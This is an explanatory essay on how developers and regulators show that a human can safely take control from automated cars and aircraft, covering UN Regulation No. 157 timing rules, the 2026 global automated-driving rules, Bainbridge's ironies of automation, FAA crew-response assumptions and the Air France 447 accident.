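# Human takeover from autonomous systems: how to show that an operator can safely take control

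## What a takeover is and why it has to be demonstrated

A takeover is the passage of control from an automated vehicle or aircraft to an operator, who may be a driver, a pilot or someone at a remote station. Many automated systems drive or fly on their own in the conditions their designers planned for, and signal the operator to take over when those conditions end or a part fails. The takeover is complete once the operator has stable control and understands the situation, which can be well after they touch the wheel. Developers who rely on the operator to take over, and the regulators who approve their products, need evidence that the operator will manage it.

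A car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway while its driver reads. An automated lane keeping system steers it within its lane and controls its speed without further input from the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows such systems to operate at up to 130 km/h, compared with 60 km/h in its first version. The lane markings run out at some roadworks ahead, so the car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, using a light and either a sound or a vibration. If the driver does nothing, the car will stop by itself, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request starts before beginning to stop, unless there has been a severe failure. If its speed stays at 130 km/h, it travels about 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking to a halt at 4 m/s², the most the car should normally aim for in such a stop, takes roughly another 163 metres.

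The time budget is the time between the request and the moment by which the driver must have control to avoid harm to the people involved. It depends on the road, not on those ten seconds. For an event on the planned route, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that is a little over half a kilometre ahead. For roadworks detected on the way, the car makes the request as soon as its sensors pick them up, and the budget depends on how much road is left.

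### The stages and the condition

Within the time budget, the driver has to notice the request, perhaps over music, then look up and find the road, the mirrors and the instruments. She has to understand what she sees, for example that the lane bends left between the cones and that a van is alongside. Then she decides what to do, acts with her hands and feet, and stabilises the car by correcting her first movement until speed and position are where she wants them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as cycling through sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a takeover, a person has to start the same cycle from scratch while the vehicle keeps moving.

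The basic condition, with every term in seconds, is then

time budget > notice + look + understand + decide + act + stabilise

and the action must also be the right one. A driver who brakes hard one second after the request, with a lorry close behind, has been quick and has made matters worse. Nor do the stages always run in this order. A startled driver may grip the wheel and steer before knowing why, so that the takeover time, which runs from the request to the first deliberate control action, can be short in a takeover that has barely begun.

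The terms on the right also differ between people and between roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports that takeover time varies too much across drivers and contexts for any fixed time budget to fit them all. A budget equal to what the median driver needs would leave about half of drivers short. The review proposes predicting the takeover time and adding a modest buffer, because outcomes get worse again when the budget is unnecessarily long. The inequality is therefore a claim about what proportion of drivers, in what proportion of situations, get through every stage in time and do the right thing.

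### Which vehicles need a takeover

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must respond to takeover requests, which makes the driver the fallback user. At Level 4, the system needs no human fallback within its limits, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on computer systems that borrows the scale, distinguishes Level 4 from Level 3 by who is responsible for the fallback, not by driving skill. This seems right, because a Level 3 car may drive as well as a Level 4 car in ordinary conditions, and the two differ only when those conditions end and the Level 3 car needs its driver to take over.

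These limits define the operational design domain, which is the set of road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites an ISO standard under which a vehicle at the edge of this domain starts either a transition to the fallback user or a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE defines that condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue.

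The risk can be reduced without being low. A car that has halted in a live motorway lane in fog arguably meets the definition, and *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes more generally that a vehicle is not necessarily in an acceptable state after the manoeuvre. A car's ability to stop therefore does not determine whether its driver needs to be able to take over, because stopping may replace one hazard with another on a busy road, even though it makes a missed request nearly harmless on a quiet one.

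### Why automation weakens its own fallback

Relying on the operator was a problem long before self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described it in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system still leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, which are unlikely to be the easy ones.

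In her account, physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring the automation may have become a novice again. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. Operators who have lost this skill may set the process swinging when they take over, then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Because a takeover usually happens when something is wrong, it calls for unusual actions from someone with more skill and a lighter workload than average, and the operator is likely to have neither.

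Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the process. People retrieve best what they use often, and Bainbridge thought that they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, and that takes time to work out. In manually controlled plants, they might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to do so. A stretch of motorway is simpler than a chemical plant, so the comparison with ten seconds is only rough, but in both cases, as Bainbridge inferred, anyone who has to act at once does so on minimal information.

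Watching the system may not keep an operator prepared to take over. Bainbridge pointed to vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

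*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and not all of the argument applies to cars. Most drivers who use automation on the motorway still drive by hand elsewhere, so their steering skills probably fade more slowly than a plant operator's manual skills. The part about attention and understanding applies better, and it has experimental support. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task, automated it with an expert system (a program that reaches decisions from stored knowledge), and studied what happened when the program failed. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the person had kept. Endsley and Kiris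 thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in less because they are watching decisions rather than making them.

Human factors researchers describe an operator in this state as out of the loop. Evidence from one navigation task indicates that the operator loses time in understanding the situation and deciding what to do, although it can't establish how many seconds a driver would lose on a road. A louder alarm shortens only the time the operator takes to notice the problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined a possible remedy, intermediate levels of automation that keep the person involved. Designers had usually given each task wholly to the human or wholly to the machine.

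Some takeovers begin without a request, because a system can issue one only for trouble it can detect. Endsley's company, SA Technologies, divided the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding what state it is in, in slides from 2000. The slides include the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. If that account is right, the automation was doing what the crew had selected and had no failure to report.

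### Reasonable demands

A developer therefore cannot simply state in a safety argument that "the driver takes over". The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of engineers and other specialists, publishes guidance on autonomous systems, SCSC-153B. Under its objective PLT3-1, safety-related demands on people who interact with the machine must be reasonable. The guidance lists monitoring, and taking over when conditions are abnormal, as a demand of this kind, and concludes that "a system cannot be made safe by asking people to perform unreasonable actions".

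How much it is reasonable to demand of people depends on who they are and how often they must perform the action. A function for any member of the public should be less demanding than one for selected, trained and certified staff. Repetition matters because people will perform the action many times over the life of a system. Even if the demand on each driver seems modest and drivers handle 99 takeovers in 100 correctly, a fleet will have 10,000 failures over a million takeovers.

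Objective PLT3-2 in the same guidance concerns interfaces, partly because people with poor situation awareness have overridden machines they should have left alone. PLT3-3 concerns training. The working group thinks operators may still need it even where automation has lightened their work, because their role has changed. Software updates also make earlier training out of date by changing the machine's behaviour. The group warns against trying so hard to save on retraining that operation becomes unsafe.

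Few people would dispute PLT3-1, but it is harder to apply because "reasonable" has no threshold. The working group itself does not yet regard its objectives as proven through use. McDermid and colleagues judge that such generic frameworks generally do not provide objective criteria for compliance. At the University of York, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Considering human/machine interactions* identifies the handover of control, and the situation awareness it may require, as a particular concern. A related entry, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Human/machine interactions*, lists its practical guidance as "To be determined".

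Regulators still want a demonstration. For the car on the motorway, the manufacturer has to show an inspecting body that the takeover request leaves "sufficient time" for a safe transition, though the United Nations requirement gives no figure for what is sufficient. Manufacturers often demonstrate this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The proposal for those rules, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to document a safety case for the entire driving task.

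Bainbridge had already suggested several ways to deal with a weak fallback. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For somewhat slower failures, operators might gain time by using responses they had drilled on a realistic simulator. Computers could also give advice, though she expected people to react more slowly when following it than when working from their own plan.

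People disagree along similar lines today. Supporters of Level 3 driving think an ordinary driver can be the fallback if the car monitors the driver and gives enough warning. The usual position in aviation is that designers may assume how a trained crew will respond to a failure, then test whether real crews respond that way. Sceptics of both positions reply that the machine must be able to reach safety without a takeover, so that nobody's life depends on how quickly a person notices the problem. Others would keep the human in control throughout and have the machine advise.

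## The view that a warned and monitored driver can be the fallback

Supporters of Level 3 can accept Bainbridge's point that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, because at Level 3 nobody has to watch. The car steers, brakes and deals with emergencies while the driver reads or writes emails. The driver only has to stay in the seat, stay awake and respond when the car gives notice. The car checks throughout the trip that the driver can still respond, and it stops by itself if no response comes. Supporters can fairly argue that this demands less of a person than a supervised Level 2 system, whose driver has to catch errors the car misses.

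Level 3 also meets the Safety Critical Systems Club's objective that demands on people be reasonable reasonably well. Most licence holders can take the wheel when a car tells them to, and one missed request need not hurt anybody. But the notice, the monitoring and the automatic stop must each compensate for the others' gaps. UN Regulation No. 157 is the best place to see whether they do, because it sets requirements for all three that an authority can check before a car goes on sale. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

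### What the car has to manage alone

Under the United Nations regulation, an automated lane keeping system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. While active, the system is responsible for the whole driving task, including handling its own failures. It must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Where the regulation sets no specific test, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. When braking at less than 5 m/s² would no longer avoid a collision, the car brakes as hard as necessary or swerves without the driver's help.

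The ten-second minimum limits how soon the car may stop waiting for its driver and begin the minimal risk manoeuvre, but it doesn't guarantee ten seconds of clear road. A car that drives itself at 130 km/h must be able to detect a target at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs about 130 metres to stop. A car with the minimum sensor range can therefore stop short of a blocked lane if it starts braking within about half a second, but it cannot hold its speed for ten seconds while it waits for the driver. It has to issue the request and slow down as soon as it detects the problem, and if the driver does nothing, it stops behind the obstacle.

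This is probably the strongest part of the Level 3 case. When the sensors recognise a hazard, nobody's life should depend on how fast the driver looks up. But if the sensors miss a hazard, the car neither brakes nor issues a takeover request, and the driver may be reading, as Level 3 allows.

The driver is expected to take over when the system reaches its limits. The manufacturer must declare, in the documents it submits for approval, the types of situation in which the car will ask the driver to do so. If a failure means that the system can no longer meet the regulation, the car must start the request as soon as it detects the failure.

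### Checking that the driver is available

The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. Even while the driver is seated, the car must have at least two separate signs, each from the last 30 seconds, that the driver is available. The regulation's examples are an input to a control that only the driver uses, blinking, eye closure, and a conscious movement of the head or body. If the car has fewer than two signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

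Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has registered two such signs. If the manufacturer uses the full allowances, the car treats him as unavailable after 30 seconds, warns him for 15 and then issues the request. It must then wait at least ten seconds before starting its automatic stop. By then he has been asleep for 55 seconds, and a car travelling at 130 km/h has covered about two kilometres. The regulation allows the car to treat him as unavailable sooner, and the manufacturer has to justify its choice of signs and interval with documented evidence. Supporters would add that the car drives normally during this time, so the delay matters only if something happens that requires a driver. That is unlikely on any one trip, but it will happen on some trips across a large fleet.

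Signs such as blinking and head movement show that a driver is available, meaning awake and behind the wheel. They are weak evidence that she is ready to take over, because a driver absorbed in a film also blinks and moves her head. How well any monitor can detect readiness is a separate question.

### From the request to the stop

When the takeover request starts, the car must suspend films, games and anything else unrelated to driving on its own screens. The rule doesn't cover a phone or book the driver is holding. The car shows an instruction to take over, with a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Within four seconds, it must escalate the warning and, unless it is standing still, add a constant or intermittent signal that the driver can feel. The warning stays at that level until the request ends. The car keeps driving during the request. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop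 unless traffic or an obstacle requires it.

From the tenth second the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre. The signal changes again, for example to flashing red, and the hazard lights come on. The car may very briefly brake harder than its usual limit to jolt the driver into attention. It must head for the stopping place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, but a car that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane. The driver can still take control until the car halts. After the car has halted, the system stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

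Under the original limit of 60 km/h, ten seconds of travel and the stop took about 200 metres, and a car doing 60 on a motorway is usually in slow traffic. At 130 km/h the distance is more than two and a half times as long, and the car may stop in the path of fast traffic. The amendments that raised the limit in January 2023 therefore allow speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre, which requires sensors that cover the traffic behind and to the sides as well as ahead.

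A severe failure, such as losing the power supply, the brakes or the pressure in a tyre, removes much of this protection. Under the regulation, the car may then begin stopping at once and brake harder than usual. It may no longer be able to meet the other requirements, though it must still "aim at" a safe transition to the driver. Such failures should be very rare, but they are when the driver has the least time and the car can help least. Bainbridge described a similar problem in process plants.

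### What counts as taking over

The driver generally has to be holding the steering wheel to end automated driving. She can use the same control that switched the system on. This control must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must ensure that she is in control of the steering when she uses it. She can also steer against the system with enough force for long enough, or hold the wheel while braking harder than the system does. Manufacturers may let her override the system with the accelerator too. If she brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows and issues a takeover request, but the system keeps steering.

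During a takeover request or an automatic stop, the driver can take control more easily by taking hold of the wheel. The system then switches off once it has confirmed that she is attentive, for which any one of three signs is enough: her gaze is mainly on the road ahead, she is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or her head movements are mainly directed towards driving. The force she needs to override the steering must also vary with her attentiveness, presumably so that a distracted driver has to pull harder.

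That test is modest. It excludes a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at her phone, but a driver could pass it while looking straight at a van and not realizing that it is about to enter her lane. Under the regulation, the transition ends when the system switches off, which may be well before the takeover is complete. Some provisions reduce the risk. Steering support may fade out gradually, and the car must not switch off automatic emergency braking or stability control along with the lane keeping system. While that system is active, it may weaken or suppress any driver input that it detects would lead to an imminent collision, which offers some protection if a startled driver jerks the wheel.

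The remaining gap matters because the risk of harm from one request has two parts:

risk = P(no response) × P(harm in the automatic stop) + P(response) × P(harm with the driver in control)

Monitoring and louder warnings make a driver more likely to respond to a takeover request, and an automatic stop limits the harm if the driver does not. But the automatic stop cannot protect a driver who has responded, because the system has switched off. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers miss one request in 100, and that harm follows in one case in 10,000 whether they respond or not. Over a million requests, the 10,000 missed ones would lead to one harmful event and the 990,000 answered ones to 99. Missed requests would account for a larger share of the harm if automatic stops were far more dangerous than takeovers, as they may be on a fast road without a hard shoulder. Still, a developer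 who has shown only that the car stops safely when the driver does not respond may have dealt with the smaller part of the problem.

Approved cars must record every takeover request and its cause, how the driver switched the system off, the start of each minimal risk manoeuvre and any collision the car detects. An investigator could use these records to count the requests that drivers failed to answer. Takeover times would be rough, because each timestamp need only be accurate to within one second. The cars are not required to record where the driver was looking.

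Later amendments appear to have left the timing of takeovers alone. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that follows vehicle regulation, summarises four supplements to the 2023 version, covering data records, electromagnetic interference, engine restarts and lane changes. A proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), aims to improve what regulators learn from cars on the road. Manufacturers would report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, which would have 14 days to upload the information to a secure shared database.

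### The global rules of 2026

The two texts that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted in June 2026 cover much more than lane keeping on motorways. One, UN Regulation No. 185, applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

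Neither regulation binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, it will enter into force around 30 January 2027. The global technical regulation takes effect country by country. The US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that each party is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law. A party that cannot do so gives its reasons in writing.

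Regulation No. 157 gives a driver fixed intervals of 4, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The new texts put less weight on such requirements. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. They rely more on the safety case, reports from vehicles in service and the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its set of processes for controlling safety (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). In one respect this suits takeovers, because no single time budget fits everyone. It also makes the result depend on how good the manufacturer's argument is and how closely somebody examines it.

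The scheme still includes a fallback user, and the working papers call features that can hand control to one "ADSF-1". A British proposal for the guidance would let such a car transfer control to the person inside when a police officer signals it to pull over. This takeover would be demanding because the driver would have to find the officer and understand both the instruction and the traffic.

Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, proposed that the fallback user's gaze should be directed to "the" driving task relevant area instead of "a" relevant area. The drafting group accepted the change (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and it remains in the amendments of 20 May that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The explanation proposed with it divides the area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display.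 A suitable user might have looked at one of these zones or several, depending on the feature and the situation. This could be stricter than Regulation No. 157, under which a look at the mirrors can be enough, but somebody still has to decide which zones matter in which situation.

The user must also have enough information to take over. Under a proposed explanation of this requirement, the car should present that information continuously, for example through ambient lighting, indicator lamps and changes in dashboard colour. A coloured light can show who is driving, but it is harder to see how it would help the user understand the traffic.

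Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed changes to the procedure for switching the system off, according to a second page from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The user would no longer have to touch the steering wheel, but would have to be physically in a position to operate the controls. Activities unrelated to driving would stop when the procedure begins. If too little time remained for a transition, the vehicle would have to bring itself to a minimal risk condition without starting the procedure. Adopting this last change would mean accepting much of the sceptics' argument, since the car would no longer rely on a person to take over when that person could not be expected to manage.

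### The safety case and the reports that follow

For the safety case, the manufacturer has to show that its tests of the fallback response are sufficient. A European Commission proposal for the guidance interprets "sufficient" as referring to the scope of the tests, and encourages manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios. The revised wording drops earlier references to the number of users and to statistical methods for setting the sample size. Another Commission proposal partly restores them by encouraging manufacturers to provide calculations that explain how many participants they chose. It also says that test users should reflect the people reasonably expected to use the system, so that testing is not limited to engineers. This is sensible, because an engineer who has triggered the same request many times poorly represents a driver who meets it for the first time.

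The guidance can only encourage, since it creates no new obligations, and it is still unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption, some weeks after Regulation No. 185 may enter into force. The drafting group has listed topics for later work, including switching the system off, moving from automated driving to driver assistance, data storage and the safety case itself. Until the guidance is adopted, an approval authority reviewing a safety case may have to decide for itself how many ordinary drivers a manufacturer should have tested.

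Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, raised a related objection in its comments on the draft global technical regulation. The draft requires a level of safety equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports considers this sound as a general idea but insufficient without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if nobody independent evaluates them. This warning applies most strongly to the United States, where the regulator acts mainly through enforcement and defect investigations after vehicles are on the road. Under the 1958 agreement, an authority examines the evidence before approval, but its judgement is still limited by the criteria it has.

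The draft requires manufacturers to give prompt notice of critical occurrences after deployment, report significant events within a short period and describe broader trends periodically. Consumer Reports asked the US regulator to go further in its own rules and have each report indicate whether the system had issued a takeover request or started to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and whether a remote operator had been involved. It also wants the miles driven with the system engaged to be reported, because a crash count means little without a measure of exposure.

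Measuring safety per mile is right for automated driving as a whole, but regulators would learn more about the fallback from the number of takeover requests. A system that issues one request every 5,000 miles could have an excellent crash rate per mile even if its drivers handled requests badly. If regulators knew how many requests were issued and how each one ended, they could estimate both terms of the risk described above. Regulation No. 157 already requires cars to store most of the necessary data.

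A manufacturer may also gain some choice over which rules apply. A further proposed supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation No. 157 if an authority had approved it as a feature under the new Regulation No. 185. This would avoid duplicate approvals, but Regulation No. 157's ten-second minimum would no longer apply to the system, and the case for its takeovers would rest on No. 185 alone.

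### National law and the person in the seat

The global texts leave room for stricter national rules. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that her country's corresponding regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. Such detail could partly answer Consumer Reports' objection, because manufacturers and regulators can both check whether a system meets a specific requirement on monitoring or takeover.

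UK law has focused on the legal status of the person in the seat. The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, proposed a new legal role called the user-in-charge, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted the term. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a study published by the UK government, describes the user-in-charge as someone inside the vehicle who can operate the controls while a self-driving feature is engaged but is not a driver. Like any fallback user, this person need not monitor the road but must be ready to take control on request.

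Treating the person as a user-in-charge fits the logic of Level 3 better than treating them as a driver. If the law allows someone to look away, it would be odd to blame them for what the car did in the meantime. But they become a driver again when they take control, and the law needs a definite moment for that, such as when they put a hand on the wheel or when a set period ends. They regain their understanding of the road gradually, so they may be legally responsible for the car some seconds before they know what is around it. A generous transition period would protect them from unfair prosecution, but it wouldn't by itself make the takeover safer for other road users.

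### The commercial record

Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to meet the requirements of Regulation No. 157. The German Federal Motor Transport Authority approved its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021, and the company planned to introduce it on its S-Class saloon in the first half of 2022. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Drive Pilot at the time worked only in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, on suitable stretches of German motorway with at least two lanes in each direction and no intersections. A detailed digital map and a geofence, a boundary set in software, kept drivers from using it anywhere else.

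These limits made the takeover about as easy as a Level 3 takeover can be. The car could use its map to plan for the end of its permitted road. Traffic around it was slow, and if the driver didn't respond to a takeover request, the car stopped, which took about 35 metres from top speed. Approval under these conditions shows that a manufacturer could satisfy an authority about a traffic-jam system. Even years of use without a serious crash would be little evidence that a driver can take over safely after looking up from a book at more than twice the speed, with a lane closing ahead.

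The same limits make the product hard to sell. The equipment works only in congestion on certain motorways, so most of the benefit goes to buyers who commute through traffic jams. A system that worked at higher speeds would be useful far more often, but above 60 km/h the regulation requires it to be able to change lanes during an automatic stop, which takes extra sensing. The manufacturer then has to recover the higher cost from customers who may be content with a cheaper system that they supervise.

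A company could withdraw a Level 3 option because too few people bought it, even if drivers had handled every takeover request well, or keep selling a popular one whose drivers often took over badly but had so far been lucky. Sales figures and model line-ups therefore don't show how well drivers take over. To use the commercial record as evidence about the fallback, a regulator would also need to know how many requests the cars issued and at what speeds, how many went unanswered, and what happened in the seconds after drivers took the wheel.

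## The view that a trained crew's response can be assumed and then tested

An aircraft manufacturer may write down what a competent crew would do about a failure, rely on that response in the safety assessment, and then check that crews really do it. It can do this because airlines select their pilots, train them on the aircraft they will fly, and recheck them in a simulator for as long as they keep flying, whereas a carmaker has little say in who drives its cars. Pilots rehearse failures that most of them will never meet and memorize the first steps of some emergency procedures. An airliner also usually has two pilots at the controls. Designing an airliner as though its pilots could do nothing when a part failed would be wasteful and perhaps less safe, because extra automatic protection can fail too.

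The Safety Critical Systems Club's distinction between certified staff and the public supports part of this view. Unlike a Level 3 driver, somebody on an airline flight deck is also supposed to be watching. Bainbridge's doubts about long, quiet monitoring apply fully to pilots, but supporters can answer that regular simulator checks are the kind of investment in training she asked for.

### How a crew's action earns credit

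Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for airliners requires a manufacturer to identify the ways a system can fail, rate how bad each effect would be, and show that worse effects are correspondingly less likely. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular on autopilots from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, gives ratings from earlier certification programmes. Those programmes rated unrecoverable loss of control over the flight path as catastrophic. Hazardous effects included a stall, even if the crew recovered from it, and a bank of more than 60 degrees en route. A deviation that might injure passengers was major, and the circular notes that people may be walking about the cabin or holding hot drinks.

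The crew can change the rating. A failure that would kill everyone on board if nobody acted may count as major if the pilots will stop it in time, and the equipment then has to meet only the requirements for a major failure. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

rate of the worst outcome = rate of the failure × P(crew does not respond correctly in time)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a part fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If crews mishandle one such failure in 1,000, the worst outcome occurs once in 100 million hours, but if they mishandle one in ten, it occurs once in a million. Engineers can estimate the part's failure rate from component tests and service records, but they often have no estimate of the crew's error rate. A joint study by the FAA and industry found in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.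 The decision to credit the crew's response therefore tends to be a yes-or-no judgement, and a "yes" in effect assumes that crews never mishandle the failure.

The rules attach conditions to this assumption. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume the crew will respond appropriately partly because manufacturers must also show that controls and warnings minimise crew errors. Section 25.1322 requires alerts that allow the crew to identify the problem and work out what to do, including when several alerts appear together. Section 25.1302 covers flight-deck design and crew error more broadly.

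*14 C.F.R. § 25.1329* prohibits autopilot malfunctions that create hazardous loads or deviations, but it "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". The FAA's circular gives that period in seconds.

The circular also tells a manufacturer that relies on crew action to state what will prompt the crew, such as motion, an alert or a display, and what the crew will then do. The FAA expects analysis to be enough for most failures. It may want a simulator or flight test where the pilot's recognition of the failure needs justifying, though a failure expected less than once in ten million flight hours needs no flight test, however severe. Evaluations should use a representative range of pilots, and the manufacturer should document what it assumes about their training and skill. Where nobody can measure the crew's performance, the FAA accepts rating scales,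 questionnaires and interviews. A pilot's opinion that a task was manageable is useful but weaker evidence than a record of what the pilot did and when.

### Three seconds in cruise

In such a test, someone introduces the failure, and the pilot recognises its effects, reacts and recovers. The recognition point is when a pilot who cannot see outside may be expected to realise that action is needed. The cue can be an instrument, an alert or the aircraft's movement, though a remote pilot would not feel that movement. Movement of the control column or wheel alone does not count as a cue. For a hardover, which drives a control to its limit almost at once, recognition should not normally take less than one second.

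The test pilot must then wait before starting the recovery. In climb, cruise, descent and holding, the wait is three seconds from the recognition point. It is one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach, where the FAA presumes pilots are paying closer attention, and there is no delay in the last 80 feet or so before landing. These delays partly correct for the test pilot knowing that a failure is coming, but they cannot reproduce the surprise or the uncertainty about what has gone wrong.

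Take an airliner in level cruise whose autopilot develops a fault and rolls it to the right at a steady six degrees per second, a rate chosen only for illustration. The bank at which recovery begins is

starting bank + roll rate × (recognition time + reaction time)

If a fault rolls the aircraft at 6 degrees per second, and the pilot takes one second to recognise it and three to react, the bank reaches 24 degrees before the pilot acts. This is well below the 60 degrees classed as hazardous in earlier programmes. The pilot then disconnects or overpowers the autopilot and rolls level, and must be able to do so without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force on the controls. At 15 degrees per second, however, the aircraft would reach 60 degrees just as the pilot began to act, and would keep rolling until the correction took effect. The designer would then have to limit how fast the autopilot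 can roll the aircraft, add a monitor that catches the fault earlier, or accept a more severe rating for the fault and show that it occurs less often.

In the slower failure, at six degrees per second, the aircraft reaches 60 degrees after ten seconds, which leaves six seconds beyond the assumed four. That margin is comfortable for a pilot who is watching the instruments, but it may be less so for one who is eating.

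In a gradual failure, or slowover, the result depends much more on the alert than on the pilot's reactions, because most of the time passes before the three seconds start. Suppose the autopilot lets the aircraft sink at 1,500 feet per minute and an alert sounds when it is 300 feet below its selected altitude. The circular allows the manufacturer to assume that the pilot recognises the failure from this alert, which sounds after 12 seconds. Three seconds later the aircraft is 375 feet low. Levelling off with an extra half g, about the most that the circular allows in calculating height loss, takes roughly another 20 feet. The total loss is just under 400 feet, and neighbouring cruising levels are typically 1,000 feet apart. A slow roll can be worse because, as the circular accepts, the pilot may not recognise the sideways motion for a significant time unless the aircraft has a bank-angle alert.

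An earlier FAA circular, dated July 1968 (Federal Register, 1999), defended the delays of three seconds and one second as reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance makes it doubtful that anyone monitors properly through a night over the ocean, even when procedures require it. A better defence is that most cruise failures are gentle enough for a much slower pilot to cope with. The manufacturer could show this by calculating how long the crew has before the deviation becomes hazardous, as well as checking that a three-second response is fast enough.

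### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when the pitot probes it used to measure airspeed became blocked. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft crashed in the Atlantic. According to the NTSB's summary, the French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the successive failure messages, or connect those messages with the procedure they needed.

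In the example of the rolling aircraft, the pilot can tell from the movement both that there is a fault and how to correct it. After a disconnection caused by blocked probes, the crew must fly the aircraft while some of their readings are unreliable, with no direct indication of which ones. A pilot could take hold of the controls well within three seconds and still be near the beginning of the takeover. The accident is therefore evidence against using reaction time as a stand-in for the whole takeover, but it isn't evidence that three seconds is too short to start an obvious recovery, which is what the figure measures.

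The current circular covers automatic disconnections, including those that follow sensor failures. The manufacturer should analyse them across the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes, and evaluate the jolt, the warnings and the pilot's workload during recovery. The circular also covers problems that an autopilot can hide. When ice builds up on the wings, the autopilot may compensate until it disconnects, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that suddenly handles badly. Under the heading "bark before bite", the circular therefore discusses alerts that come before such a jolt.

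A manufacturer could follow all of this and still miss what happened to flight 447 if its simulator session disconnected the autopilot without the accompanying stream of messages. French investigators recommended that Europe's regulator study a dedicated warning to help crews understand the situation when the aircraft's monitoring has been triggered. The recommendation was closed in February 2019, almost ten years after the crash, with a response classified as "partially adequate".

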